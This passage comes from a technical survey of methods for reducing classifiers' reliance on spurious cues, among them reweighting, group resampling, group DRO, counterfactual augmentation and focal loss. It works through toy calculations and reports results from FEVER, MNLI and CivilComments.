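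where L_i is the classifier's usual loss on example i. The weights depend only on the claims and their labels, so they can be used with any model.

Suppose that a phrase occurs in 100 claims, of which 83 are refuted, ten are supported and seven lack enough information. If we ignore the penalty and all other phrases, the refuted claims keep their weight of 1, for a total of 83. For the other two classes to match that total, each supported claim needs a weight of 8.3 (an α of 7.3), and each claim that lacks enough information needs 11.9 (an α of 10.9). The total weight rises from 100 to 249, and the 17 counterexamples now account for two thirds of it.

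Giving all 17 counterexamples the same weight shows how the share of "refutes" falls:

| Weight of each counterexample | Weighted share of "refutes" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.35 |
| 9.8 | 0.33 |

The first doubling lowers the share by 12 points, while going from 9 to 9.8 lowers it by less than two, so the last part of the correlation is the hardest to remove.

The calculation gets harder when phrases occur together. A supported claim that an American actor did not attend college is a counterexample for "did not", so extra weight on it helps to balance that phrase. But "American actor" usually occurs with "supports" in the training set, and the same extra weight strengthens that association. The weights therefore have to be a compromise between phrases. Reweighting cannot balance a phrase that occurs with only one label, like the name Ana Ruiz in the toy set.

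### Why balanced phrases helped so little on FEVER

As intended, the weights reduced the association between the cue phrases and the "refutes" label in the training data. The share of "refutes" among claims with "did not" fell from 0.83 to 0.35, and the shares for the label's other nine top phrases ended between 0.30 and 0.35. The local mutual information between "did not" and "refutes" fell by 90%, from 1,478 to 144 millionths. It stayed above zero, so the phrase was still weakly associated with the label.

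Schuster and colleagues then trained BERT and an older model, ESIM, with and without the weights. They tested both on the supported and refuted claims of the ordinary development set and on the new pairs of the Symmetric set:

| Model | Ordinary set, unweighted | Ordinary set, weighted | New pairs, unweighted | New pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 84.6% | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 76.0% | 55.9% | 59.3% |

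BERT gained 3.3 points on the new pairs, or about 24 of the 717, and lost 1.6 points on the ordinary set. ESIM gained about as much and lost 4.8 points. Some loss is expected on the ordinary set because it shares the training set's cues. BERT's gain is about twice the standard deviation between training runs of ordinary BERT. The gain is probably real, since both models show it, but it closes only an eighth of BERT's original 28-point gap between the two sets.

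One likely reason is that the phrases are only some of the cues. About a third of the refuted development claims contain one of the 1,000 highest-ranked phrases for that label. The weights also balance each phrase separately, so combinations of phrases, sentence length and style can still predict the label. The method uses only the claims, so it cannot correct for cues that involve both texts, such as a negation in only one of them. A claim-only classifier trained with the same weights would show how much information about the label remains in the claims, but Schuster and colleagues do not report one.

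Making a cue less useful also does not necessarily teach a model to compare a claim with its evidence. Reweighting adds no new examples, so for the rarer wordings the model has to learn the comparison from the same few counterexamples, each given more weight. Part of the gap may also come from general knowledge, which can mislead BERT on the new pairs whose evidence is false in the real world.

### Hate speech and dialect

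Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, applied the same formulas to two collections of tweets. The Waseem dataset has 19,697 tweets labelled as racism, sexism or neither, and the Davidson dataset has 24,783 labelled as hate, offensive or neither. Both come from keyword searches, which creates cues. For example, one of the search terms for the Waseem dataset was the hashtag of an Australian cooking show, because viewers had posted many sexist tweets about its female contestants.

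The hard test concerned dialect. Earlier researchers had used census data on where Twitter users live to estimate how closely the wording of a tweet matches that of different ethnic groups. Mozafari and colleagues drew 10,000 tweets resembling African American English and 10,000 resembling the English of white Americans. They then compared the average probability that BERT gave to each abusive label. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment:

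| Training data | Label | Ratio, unweighted | Ratio, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Racism | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Hate | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The ratio fell for all four labels but stayed above 1. The most consequential change was probably for "offensive", whose average probability fell from 36% to 19% for African American English and from 14% to 11% for white-aligned tweets. The more dramatic ratio for racism is based on small probabilities, since BERT originally gave this label an average of 4.9% for one group and 0.5% for the other. For "hate", some of the improvement came from a rise in the average for white-aligned tweets, from 2.6% to 3.1%.

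These tweets have no labels for abuse, so the ratios cannot show whether individual decisions became more accurate. On the ordinary test sets, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 81 to 78 for the Waseem data and from 91 to 86 for the Davidson data. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between dialects partly to vocabulary that the weights did not cover and partly to what BERT had learned before it was trained on either dataset. Both explanations fit the method, which balances two-word phrases in the training tweets and so addresses only some of the many small differences between dialects.

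### Why weights can fade during training

Weights matter most when a classifier cannot fit every training example. The toy classifier that uses only "did not" must give the 36 refuted claims and the four counterexamples the same label, so the weights determine which group it gets right. A large network can often fit every example, in which case the weights matter less.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, trained on data that such a boundary can separate without error. For an example on the correct side, the cross-entropy is roughly e^(−s × d), where d is the example's distance from the boundary and s is the overall size of the model's parameters. Because this loss is never quite zero, training continues to lower it by increasing s indefinitely, even after the classifier gets every training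 example right.

Multiplying the loss by a weight v gives v × e^(−s × d), which equals e^(−(s × d − ln v)). A weight of 9.8 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from s × d. That is a lot when s is small and hardly anything when s is large. The table compares an unweighted example close to the boundary with a heavily weighted one twice as far away:

| Parameter size s | Loss at distance 1, weight 1 | Loss at distance 2, weight 9.8 |
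|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.00044 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00000002 |

At first, the weighted example contributes more to the loss, but by the last row, the example closer to the boundary contributes over 2,000 times as much. Eventually, only the examples nearest the boundary affect where it lies, and it settles at the maximum-margin solution, where its distance from the nearest examples on both sides is as large as possible. This solution depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

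Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in 2017. Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether it also holds for practical networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected how often the networks classified images as dogs early in training, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. By then, networks with different class weights gave the same label to 82% of the test images on average, compared with 78% for networks with the same class weights but different random starting points, so changing the class weights made no more difference than changing the starting point. The result was the same when they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images.

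Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, and the effect of the weights faded there too. But the models with the most extreme weights needed over 100 passes through the training data to settle. BERT is usually trained for three or four, and Schuster and colleagues and Mozafari and colleagues both used three. Fading is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the small gain on FEVER, although it would be a risk in longer training. Byrd and Lipton also weighted whole classes rather than counterexamples to a cue, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about phrase-based weights.

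A replication has confirmed the main finding for images, but it did not test text. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, used the same cat and dog images with weights of up to 128:1, and the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes through the training data. When one class was up to 16 times as common as the other, weighting the loss did not correct the imbalance. In a simpler test on two interlocking crescents of points, the effect depended on the model's capacity. The weights still influenced a linear classifier, which cannot separate the crescents, after 10,000 passes, while a small neural network separated them and ended with the same boundary whatever the weights.

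### Keeping the weights effective

Early stopping, or ending training before the model has fully fitted the data, preserves the effect of the weights because the parameters have not yet grown large. L2 regularisation does something similar by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. In experiments by Byrd and Lipton, and in those by Vo, it restored part of the effect when the classes were equally common. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training and does not penalise large parameters, did not. The drawback of L2 regularisation is that the effect of a weight then depends on the size of the penalty, an unrelated setting, so a weight of nine can mean a strong correction or almost none.

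Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory for these observations. For linear classifiers and separable data, they proved that the distance between the current solution and the maximum-margin solution is at most a constant times

(ln n + D + M) / (γ × ln t)

Here n is the number of examples, t the number of training steps and γ the largest possible margin. The weights appear only in D and M. M limits how extreme they can be, and D measures how far they are from the weights that best suit the maximum-margin solution. Those ideal weights are concentrated on the examples closest to the boundary. The expression goes to zero as t grows, so the weights affect how fast training converges but not which solution it reaches.

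The logarithm makes this slow, since going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. In practice, training nearly always stops while the weights can still matter. Xu and colleagues also proved that the weights affect the final solution when the data cannot be separated. For neural networks, they showed that the final margin does not depend on the weights if regularisation is very weak, but the proof excludes networks with bias terms (constants added within each layer), which BERT has. They warn that early stopping and strong regularisation also change the margin, so a visible effect of the weights does not guarantee better results on new data.

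In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain what the weights do early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had progressed evenly on all four by step 70. Their simplified mathematical model reproduces this order and ends at the same point with or without weights. If counterexamples to a cue behave like the rare digits, a few passes of weighted training could teach a model about them before it comes to rely on the cue.

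Another option is to change the loss. The argument that the weights' effect fades relies on cross-entropy shrinking exponentially. If the loss of a correctly classified example were instead 1 / (s × d), s would cancel out, and the weighted example in the table above would contribute 4.9 times as much as the closer one at every value of s. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that with losses of this kind, the weights continue to affect the final solution of a linear classifier, and its experiments suggest the same for neural networks.

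Another option is to limit what the model can fit. Last-layer retraining does this by retraining only the final layer of a finished network, using examples the network has not seen before. This layer often has too few parameters to separate them. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) found that weights work here but need to be larger than the class ratio. If 17% of the examples belong to the rare class, the usual weight is 83/17, or 4.9. Their formula, derived for idealised data with two classes, gives 6.5 when there is one parameter for every ten examples and 10.4 when there is one for every five. When they tested it on images, fewer examples also required larger weights.

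### The cost of large weights

Large weights make the result depend on a few examples. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the phrase with 83 refuted claims and 17 counterexamples, full balance gives 249² / 1,756, or about 35, so the 100 weighted claims provide roughly as much information as 35 equally weighted ones.

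Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, treat the choice of weights as a trade-off between bias and variance. A small weight on the rare group leaves the model biased towards the common group, while a large one makes it sensitive to which few rare-group examples are in the training set. They calculated the best weight for a linear regression on two groups that differ only by a constant. If the rare group makes up 17% of the data, a weight of 4.9 would balance the groups. With ten parameters and noise whose variance equals the squared difference between the groups, the best weight is 2.8 for 100 examples and 4.8 for 10,000.

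This seems to contradict Stromberg and colleagues, who recommend going beyond full balance when data are limited. The recommendations differ mainly because the goals do. Holstege and colleagues minimise the average loss on a test population with equal groups, whereas Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error of the worst-performing class, even if the error of the other class rises. Anyone choosing weights therefore has to decide first which goal matters more.

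With a model as large as BERT, reweighting can do more harm as training continues. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments with extra weight on the toxic comments, which were outnumbered almost eight to one. As training continued, worst-group accuracy collapsed until it was no better than without weights. They believe that the model overfitted the smallest group of toxic comments, each of which counted heavily in the loss. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. These weights corrected for class size rather than a cue, but phrase-based weights also concentrate the loss on a few examples.

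Reweighting can also give more influence to mislabelled examples, which train the model to give the wrong answer. At the error rate that Thorne and colleagues found in FEVER, one or two of the 17 counterexamples would be refuted claims with the wrong label. Full balance raises each one's share of the phrase's total weight from 1% to between 3% and 5%. Checking the labels of the most heavily weighted claims by hand is a quick precaution, since there are few of them.

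Milder weights reduce both problems. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 as a common remedy for unstable weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the square root, which they say worked reliably in earlier studies of class imbalance. Taking the square root lowers the weights of the 17 counterexamples from 8.3 and 11.9 to 2.9 and 3.4. The effective sample size rises from 35 to 74, but examples labelled "refutes" still carry 61% of the phrase's weight, so much of the cue remains.

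## Resampling to balance groups

Unlike reweighting, resampling does not change the loss function, so it also works when someone else controls the training. For example, people who fine-tune a closed language model can choose the training examples but not the loss. For this reason, *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* (2025) recommends fine-tuning such models on more examples that contradict frequent cues.

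### Four ways to balance a dataset

Idrissi and colleagues compared four simple schemes. Class subsampling drops random examples from the larger classes until every class is as small as the smallest, and group subsampling does the same for groups. Both happen once, before training. Class-balanced sampling and group-balanced sampling are forms of oversampling. They keep all the data but draw examples from the smaller classes or groups more often, so that each batch contains, on average, the same number from each.

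The two kinds of subsampling keep very different amounts of data:

| | MNLI, examples kept | CivilComments, examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 206,175 | 269,038 |
| Class subsampling | 205,866 (99.9%) | 61,030 (22.7%) |
| Group subsampling | 9,126 (4.4%) | 50,924 (18.9%) |

The smallest of MNLI's six groups contains 1,521 entailments with a negation word, so group subsampling keeps 1,521 examples from each group, or 9,126 in total. Group-balanced sampling keeps every example, but it draws each pair in the smallest group 44 times as often as an entailment without a negation word. CivilComments has four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions an identity, and the smallest has 12,731 comments.

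Because the classes in MNLI are already almost equal, class subsampling removes only 309 pairs and leaves the negation cue as strong as before.

### Results on two text datasets

Idrissi and colleagues trained BERT for up to seven passes through each dataset. For every method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and ran each combination five times. They then chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, so even the methods that train without such labels needed them at this stage. The test results were:

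| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy, MNLI | Worst-group accuracy, CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Class subsampling | No | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Both kinds of group balancing gained more than ten points on CivilComments, but only one or two on MNLI. The MNLI gains may be due to chance, because class subsampling scored 2.7 points below standard training on that dataset even though the two used practically the same data. Tuning and random variation alone can therefore produce differences of that size.

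Class subsampling did much more harm on CivilComments. It keeps all the toxic comments but only one in eight of the harmless ones. This raises the expected share of toxic comments from 16% to 61% among those that mention an identity, and from 8% to 40% among the others. Identity mentions therefore still predict toxicity, and they now matter more. A classifier given only whether a comment mentions an identity would label every comment harmless if trained on the full data, but would label every comment that mentions an identity toxic if trained on the subsample.

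This cannot be the whole explanation, because class-balanced sampling produces the same proportions and gained six points. The loss of data cannot be the whole explanation either, because group subsampling discards even more and gained ten. Class subsampling is the only one of the four schemes that both discards data and keeps the cue, which may be why it alone did worse than standard training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random deletion can leave too few examples of a group that was already small. On CivilComments, this could apply only to harmless comments, since class subsampling removes no toxic ones.

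The good result for class-balanced sampling on CivilComments depends heavily on the settings used. Worst-group accuracy varied by 15.7 points among its five best combinations of settings, compared with 0.6 points for group-balanced sampling.

### Group DRO and the exception on MNLI

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, dates from 2019 and adjusts the balance between groups during training. It minimises the largest average loss of any group:

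max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ L_i

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g, and the sum is over their losses L_i. In practice, the method gives each group a weight. It repeatedly multiplies each weight by e^(η × the group's current loss), then rescales the weights to add up to one. The constant η, which Idrissi and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how fast the weights change.

In the toy set of 100 claims, a classifier that has learned the cue has a loss of 0.11 on the refuted claims with "did not" and 2.30 on the supported ones. If the two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay the same, the supported group has nine times the weight of the refuted group after ten updates. Once the classifier improves on the supported claims, their weight grows more slowly. A rare but easy group never receives much weight, whereas balanced sampling would draw it as often as any other.

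Idrissi and colleagues think this flexibility explains why group DRO did so well on MNLI. Only 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Completely removing such a mild correlation brings a small benefit, and group subsampling discards 96% of the training data to do it. They argue that group-balanced sampling has a similar drawback if training stops early, because the classifier has then seen only some of the examples in the large groups.

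Their formula for the expected number of different examples drawn gives a rough estimate of how much data group-balanced sampling leaves out. The best model with this scheme trained for two passes. If each pass draws as many examples as the training set contains, the model saw each entailment with a negation word about 45 times and 64% of the entailments without one. Group subsampling would have kept only 2% of the entailments without a negation word, yet the two schemes scored within a point of each other. Lost data is therefore a less convincing explanation for the results of group-balanced sampling than for those of subsampling. Repeating the same 1,521 pairs so often may itself be a problem, because the model can memorise them.

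Idrissi and colleagues do not report average accuracy. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) list lower average accuracy for group DRO than for standard training, at 81.4% versus 82.1% on MNLI and 88.9% versus 92.3% on CivilComments.

### Why dropping examples differs from repeating them

On average, drawing an example more often has the same effect as giving it a larger weight. If training draws example i with probability q_i, the expected gradient is the sum of q_i × g_i, where g_i is the gradient of that example's loss. Drawing all n examples equally often and multiplying the loss of each example i by n × q_i gives the same sum.

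The individual training steps still differ. When every example is equally likely to be drawn and the batch size is 32, an MNLI entailment pair with a negation word appears in roughly one batch in four, and its large weight makes it dominate that step. With group-balanced sampling, every batch contains about five such pairs, each with a normal weight.

Subsampling removes examples, so unlike reweighting or drawing some examples more often, it can change the maximum-margin solution from the previous section. This can happen if some of the removed examples were among those closest to the boundary.

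In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed that balancing groups with weights can fail when a model is large enough to fit every training example. They used such weights to train networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, in which blond men are rare. The smallest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group accuracy was 74.4%. As the networks grew, average accuracy improved, but worst-group accuracy fell below 40%. The large networks classified every training photo correctly, but they had memorised the rare photos without learning anything from them that helped with new ones.

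With group subsampling, larger networks had higher worst-group and average accuracy. A large network trained on 3.4% of the photos reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy and 88.9% average accuracy. The smallest network, trained on all the photos with reweighting, had about the same average accuracy, at 88.7%.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that this happens because models tend to learn solutions that require little memorisation. Suppose that comparing a claim in the toy set with its evidence gives an unclear result for 25 of the 100 claims. A model that relies on the comparison has to memorise those 25, while a model that relies on "did not" has to memorise only the 18 claims that the cue gets wrong. Weights don't change these numbers. Group subsampling does, because it leaves only 16 claims, four in each group. The cue is now wrong for eight of them, while the comparison, if it fails as often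 as before, is unclear for four, so relying on the comparison now requires less memorisation.

They proved a version of this for linear classifiers with a large number of noise features, which make it possible to memorise individual examples. Among all the solutions that fit the data with a given margin, training favours the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Each memorised example adds a roughly constant amount to this sum because the noise in different examples is nearly unrelated. For suitable constants a, b and c, the sums are:

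- at most a + b × (number of examples that contradict the cue) for some solution that uses the cue and ignores the core feature
- at least c × (number of all examples) for every solution that uses the core feature and ignores the cue

When few examples contradict the cue, the first sum is smaller. If the examples that follow the cue outnumber the others by at least 2,000 to one, and the cue is much less noisy than the core feature, the classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, whether or not the training examples are weighted. Under similar conditions but without the noise features, a classifier trained on weighted examples can misclassify less than a quarter of that group.

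The theorem covers an extreme case, and the experiments used only images and artificial data. Idrissi and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters less for text classifiers if training stops at the right time, since group subsampling and group-balanced sampling performed almost equally well on both text datasets. When they considered only models trained without early stopping and with weak regularisation, however, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with group-balanced sampling and by 1.5 with group subsampling, averaged over two text and two image datasets. A typical pass through the data also took five minutes with subsampling, instead of 33 with group-balanced sampling. They therefore recommend trying subsampling first.

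### Resampling without group labels

All the group-based schemes require knowing which examples contain the cue. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, uses a classifier's mistakes instead. It first trains an ordinary model for a short time, on the assumption that this model will rely mainly on cues. It then collects the training examples the model gets wrong, repeats each a fixed number of times, and trains a new model on the enlarged dataset.

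In the toy set, a classifier that uses only the presence or absence of "did not" gets 18 claims wrong: the four supported claims with the phrase and the 14 refuted claims without it. Including each of these claims nine times balances the claims with the phrase, at 36 refuted and 36 supported. But it also increases the refuted claims without the phrase from 14 to 126, compared with 46 supported ones, so the absence of the phrase now predicts "refuted". No single number of repetitions balances both groups. In real data, the classifier's mistakes also include wrongly labelled examples and examples that are difficult for reasons unrelated to the cue.

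*Let Samples Speak* looks for the groups in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes for each text before its last layer. Li and colleagues calculate the average representation of each class in an ordinary trained model. They treat an example as a likely counterexample if it is closer to another class's average than to its own class's average. They then rescale the representation to bring the likely counterexamples in each class closer to the other examples in that class, and retrain the last layer on equal numbers of both.

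This works only if the cue has a strong influence on the representation. In their simplified model with two classes, the method separates the groups correctly if

(2ρ − 1)² × B⁴ > 1

where ρ is the share of examples that follow the cue and B is the strength of the cue relative to the feature that should decide the label. If 90% of the examples follow the cue, it has to be at least 1.12 times as strong as that feature. If only 60% do, it has to be 2.24 times as strong.

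Li and colleagues give these results for BERT:

| Method | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.1% | 68.1% | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Let Samples Speak | 80.4% | 73.1% | 87.2% | 79.5% |

Just Train Twice raises worst-group accuracy on MNLI by 4.5 points but lowers average accuracy by 3.5. The gain is uncertain, because Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 67.5% for both Just Train Twice and standard training. On CivilComments, they measured 67.8% for Just Train Twice, about the same as the 67.5% for class-balanced sampling, and Just Train Twice took about twice as long to train.

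*Let Samples Speak* scored 79.5% on CivilComments, higher than every method in the earlier table, including those with group labels, but average accuracy fell by five points. Some of the gain may come from correcting the shortage of toxic comments, which is a separate problem from reliance on identity words. The contribution of resampling is clearer in a test with photos of birds on misleading backgrounds. Resampling alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.9%, and rescaling the representation as well raised it to 91.4%.

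In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) selected 10% of the same bird photos for training, also without group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 81% to 92%, while average accuracy fell from 98% to 93%.

### Adding counterexamples that the data lack

Some phrases in real datasets, like the name Ana Ruiz in the toy set, also have no counterexamples to repeat. In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a language model to write the missing counterexamples.

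One researcher selected 14,631 training pairs containing phrases that strongly predict a label. He used GPT-5 mini to rewrite each premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" became false when the new premise placed the boys on a trampoline indoors. A panel of language models checked the new pairs, and he kept only those on which they all agreed. Each selected phrase then appeared equally often with its original label and with a different one.

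Román Jaimes started with ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, already trained on the full SNLI dataset. Further training on only the 29,262 original and rewritten pairs could make the model forget what it had learned from the rest of SNLI, so he mixed them with the same number of random SNLI pairs. He drew a new sample for each of three passes.

The model labelled both the original and rewritten versions correctly for 81.0% of 468 test examples, up from 63.5%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. However, the same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so the model may have learned something about how GPT-5 mini rewrites sentences. The procedure also leaves part of the cue in place, because it turns contradictions into entailments but never into neutral pairs, so "nobody is" still rules out the neutral label.

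### Rebalancing only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting, introduced in 2022, is a form of the last-layer retraining described in the previous section. It assumes that a network already learns the features it needs during ordinary training, but that its last layer relies too heavily on the cue. Despite its name, the method balances groups by sampling. After ordinary training without group labels, it retrains the last layer, with regularisation, on a small set with the same number of examples from every group. This set usually comes from the validation data, so few examples need group labels.

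On MNLI, Li and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 74.7% for this method and 68.1% for standard training; average accuracy was 82.1% for both. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.1% to 70.1%, but average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.2%.

Equal group sizes may not be the best choice, even for retraining only the last layer. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, trained a network on most of the data and retrained its last layer on the rest, with a separate weight for each example. To set the weights, they estimated how a small increase in each one would change the losses on a small dataset with group labels. They raised the weights expected to lower the highest group losses, retrained the layer and repeated the process.

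Worst-group accuracy reached 78.5% on MNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments, compared with 74.7% and 70.1% for Deep Feature Reweighting with the same number of group labels. The best weights gave the groups unequal totals and varied widely within groups. This supports Idrissi and colleagues' view that full balance is too crude for MNLI. The method also gave weights near zero to most counterexamples that Qiao and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled, whereas group balancing would have used them like any others. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that average accuracy falls.

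### When the source of a text predicts its label

Datasets that combine texts from several sources can contain a cue that affects every example. For example, one hospital might contribute notes mostly from patients with drug problems, while another contributes a random sample. A classifier meant to detect drug abuse can then learn to recognise the first hospital's abbreviations instead. It will make mistakes when that hospital starts sending notes from all its patients.

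Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, created this situation in six datasets. They selected training texts so that 20% from one source and 80% from the other had the positive label, and reversed these shares in the test data. In three of the datasets, a property such as genre took the place of the source. They trained BERT with 18 methods and measured the worst-group accuracy on the reversed data:

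| Task | Source or property used as the cue | Standard training | Oversampling | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Institution | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| Death in hospital | Type of admission | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| Hate speech | Dataset | 51% | 58% | 61% |
| Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 28% | 46% | 51% |
| Inference (MNLI) | Fiction or another genre | 36% | 56% | 63% |
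| Toxicity (CivilComments) | Mention of Black people | 51% | 67% | 72% |

Subsampling had the highest average of all 18 methods in both halves of the table. The contrast with the earlier MNLI results fits Idrissi and colleagues' explanation. Balancing a negation cue present in 7% of the hypotheses gained one or two points, whereas balancing a strong genre cue that affected every example gained 27. Group subsampling also discards less data for the genre cue, keeping 40% when the shares are 20% and 80%, compared with 4.4% for the negation cue.

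More complex methods gained little. Just Train Twice averaged 58% on the first three datasets and 38% on the others, almost the same as standard training. Deep Feature Reweighting, which also uses balanced data, did better, with 60% and 52%. Group DRO did not improve on standard training, but Tan and colleagues gave it only the sources as groups, not the combinations of source and label. A classifier that relies on the source can have a low average loss on both sources, so the losses give this version little signal for changing the weights.

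Tan and colleagues also measured how well the models ranked positive texts above negative ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. When they combined the texts from both sources, subsampling raised this score from 0.69 to 0.76 on the first three datasets and from 0.51 to 0.71 on the others. Within each source, the average score fell from 0.74 to 0.73 on the first three datasets and stayed at 0.69 on the others. Subsampling therefore seems to have stopped the models from relying on a text's source and to have barely changed how well they did the task itself.

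These experiments had only two sources and two labels. With many sources, subsampling can keep only as much data as the rarest combination of source and label allows. The same problem arises when a dataset has several cues. Balancing ten phrases at once in a task with three labels would mean dividing the data into 3,072 groups, many of which would probably be empty.

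## Focal loss

Just Train Twice looks for counterexamples by training a first model and collecting its mistakes. Focal loss does something similar within a single training run. Each time the model sees an example, the loss gives it a new weight that depends on how well the model currently classifies it. The formula is

FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

where p is the probability of the correct label and a larger γ discounts easy examples more.

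### The formula and its gradient

Lin and colleagues developed focal loss for image detectors, where background patches can outnumber objects by 1,000 to one. Class weights can balance objects and background, but they give a patch of clear sky the same weight as a background patch that resembles an object. On a standard benchmark, cross-entropy with the best class weights scored 31.1 out of 100, while focal loss scored 34.0 with γ = 2 and 32.2 with γ = 5. Cross-entropy worked best when objects had three times the weight of background, but focal loss with γ = 2 worked best when they had a third of background's weight, because it had already reduced the weight of most background patches.

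The table shows how much focal loss changes the loss and the gradient of an example, compared with cross-entropy:

| p | Loss factor, γ = 2 | Loss factor, γ = 5 | Gradient factor, γ = 2 | Gradient factor, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.029 | 0.00006 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.010 | 0.41 | 0.049 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 1.35 |

The loss factor is (1 − p)^γ. The gradient factor matters more because the gradient is what changes the model. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, write it as

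g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ − 1) × ln p

The first term is the loss factor. The second arises because raising p also shrinks the loss factor, which lowers the loss further. Each example now pushes the score towards its own label with strength (1 − p) × g(p, γ), instead of 1 − p under cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the push is slightly stronger than under cross-entropy when p is below about 0.3, and much weaker when p is high.

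In the toy set, a classifier that sees only "did not" gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 under cross-entropy. If training then switched to focal loss with γ = 2, the 36 refuted claims with the phrase would contribute a total gradient of 0.10 on the logit towards "refuted", and the four counterexamples would contribute 4.4 in the opposite direction. The probability would fall until the two balanced at 0.69. With γ = 5, they would balance at 0.60.

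However large γ is, the probability stays above 0.5, so this classifier still labels every claim with the phrase as refuted. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a classifier that minimises focal loss ranks the labels in the order of their true probabilities. By contrast, giving the four counterexamples a weight of nine would bring the probability down to 0.5 and make the phrase useless for predicting the label. Focal loss leaves the cue predictive, so it can help only if the model learns other features after it has learned the cue.

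### Counterexamples have to stay hard

For that to happen, p must stay low for the counterexamples, as Rajič and colleagues assume it does, until the model finds a better way to classify them. If the model instead memorises the four supported claims that contain "did not" and assigns each correct label a probability of 0.9, their gradient factor drops from 1.22 to 0.029.

Theory suggests that memorisation is a serious risk in long training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses methods that change the weights of examples during training. For linear models and very wide networks, it proves that these methods produce almost the same model as ordinary training if the model fits every example and each weight settles at a value above zero. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ordinary training,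 fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

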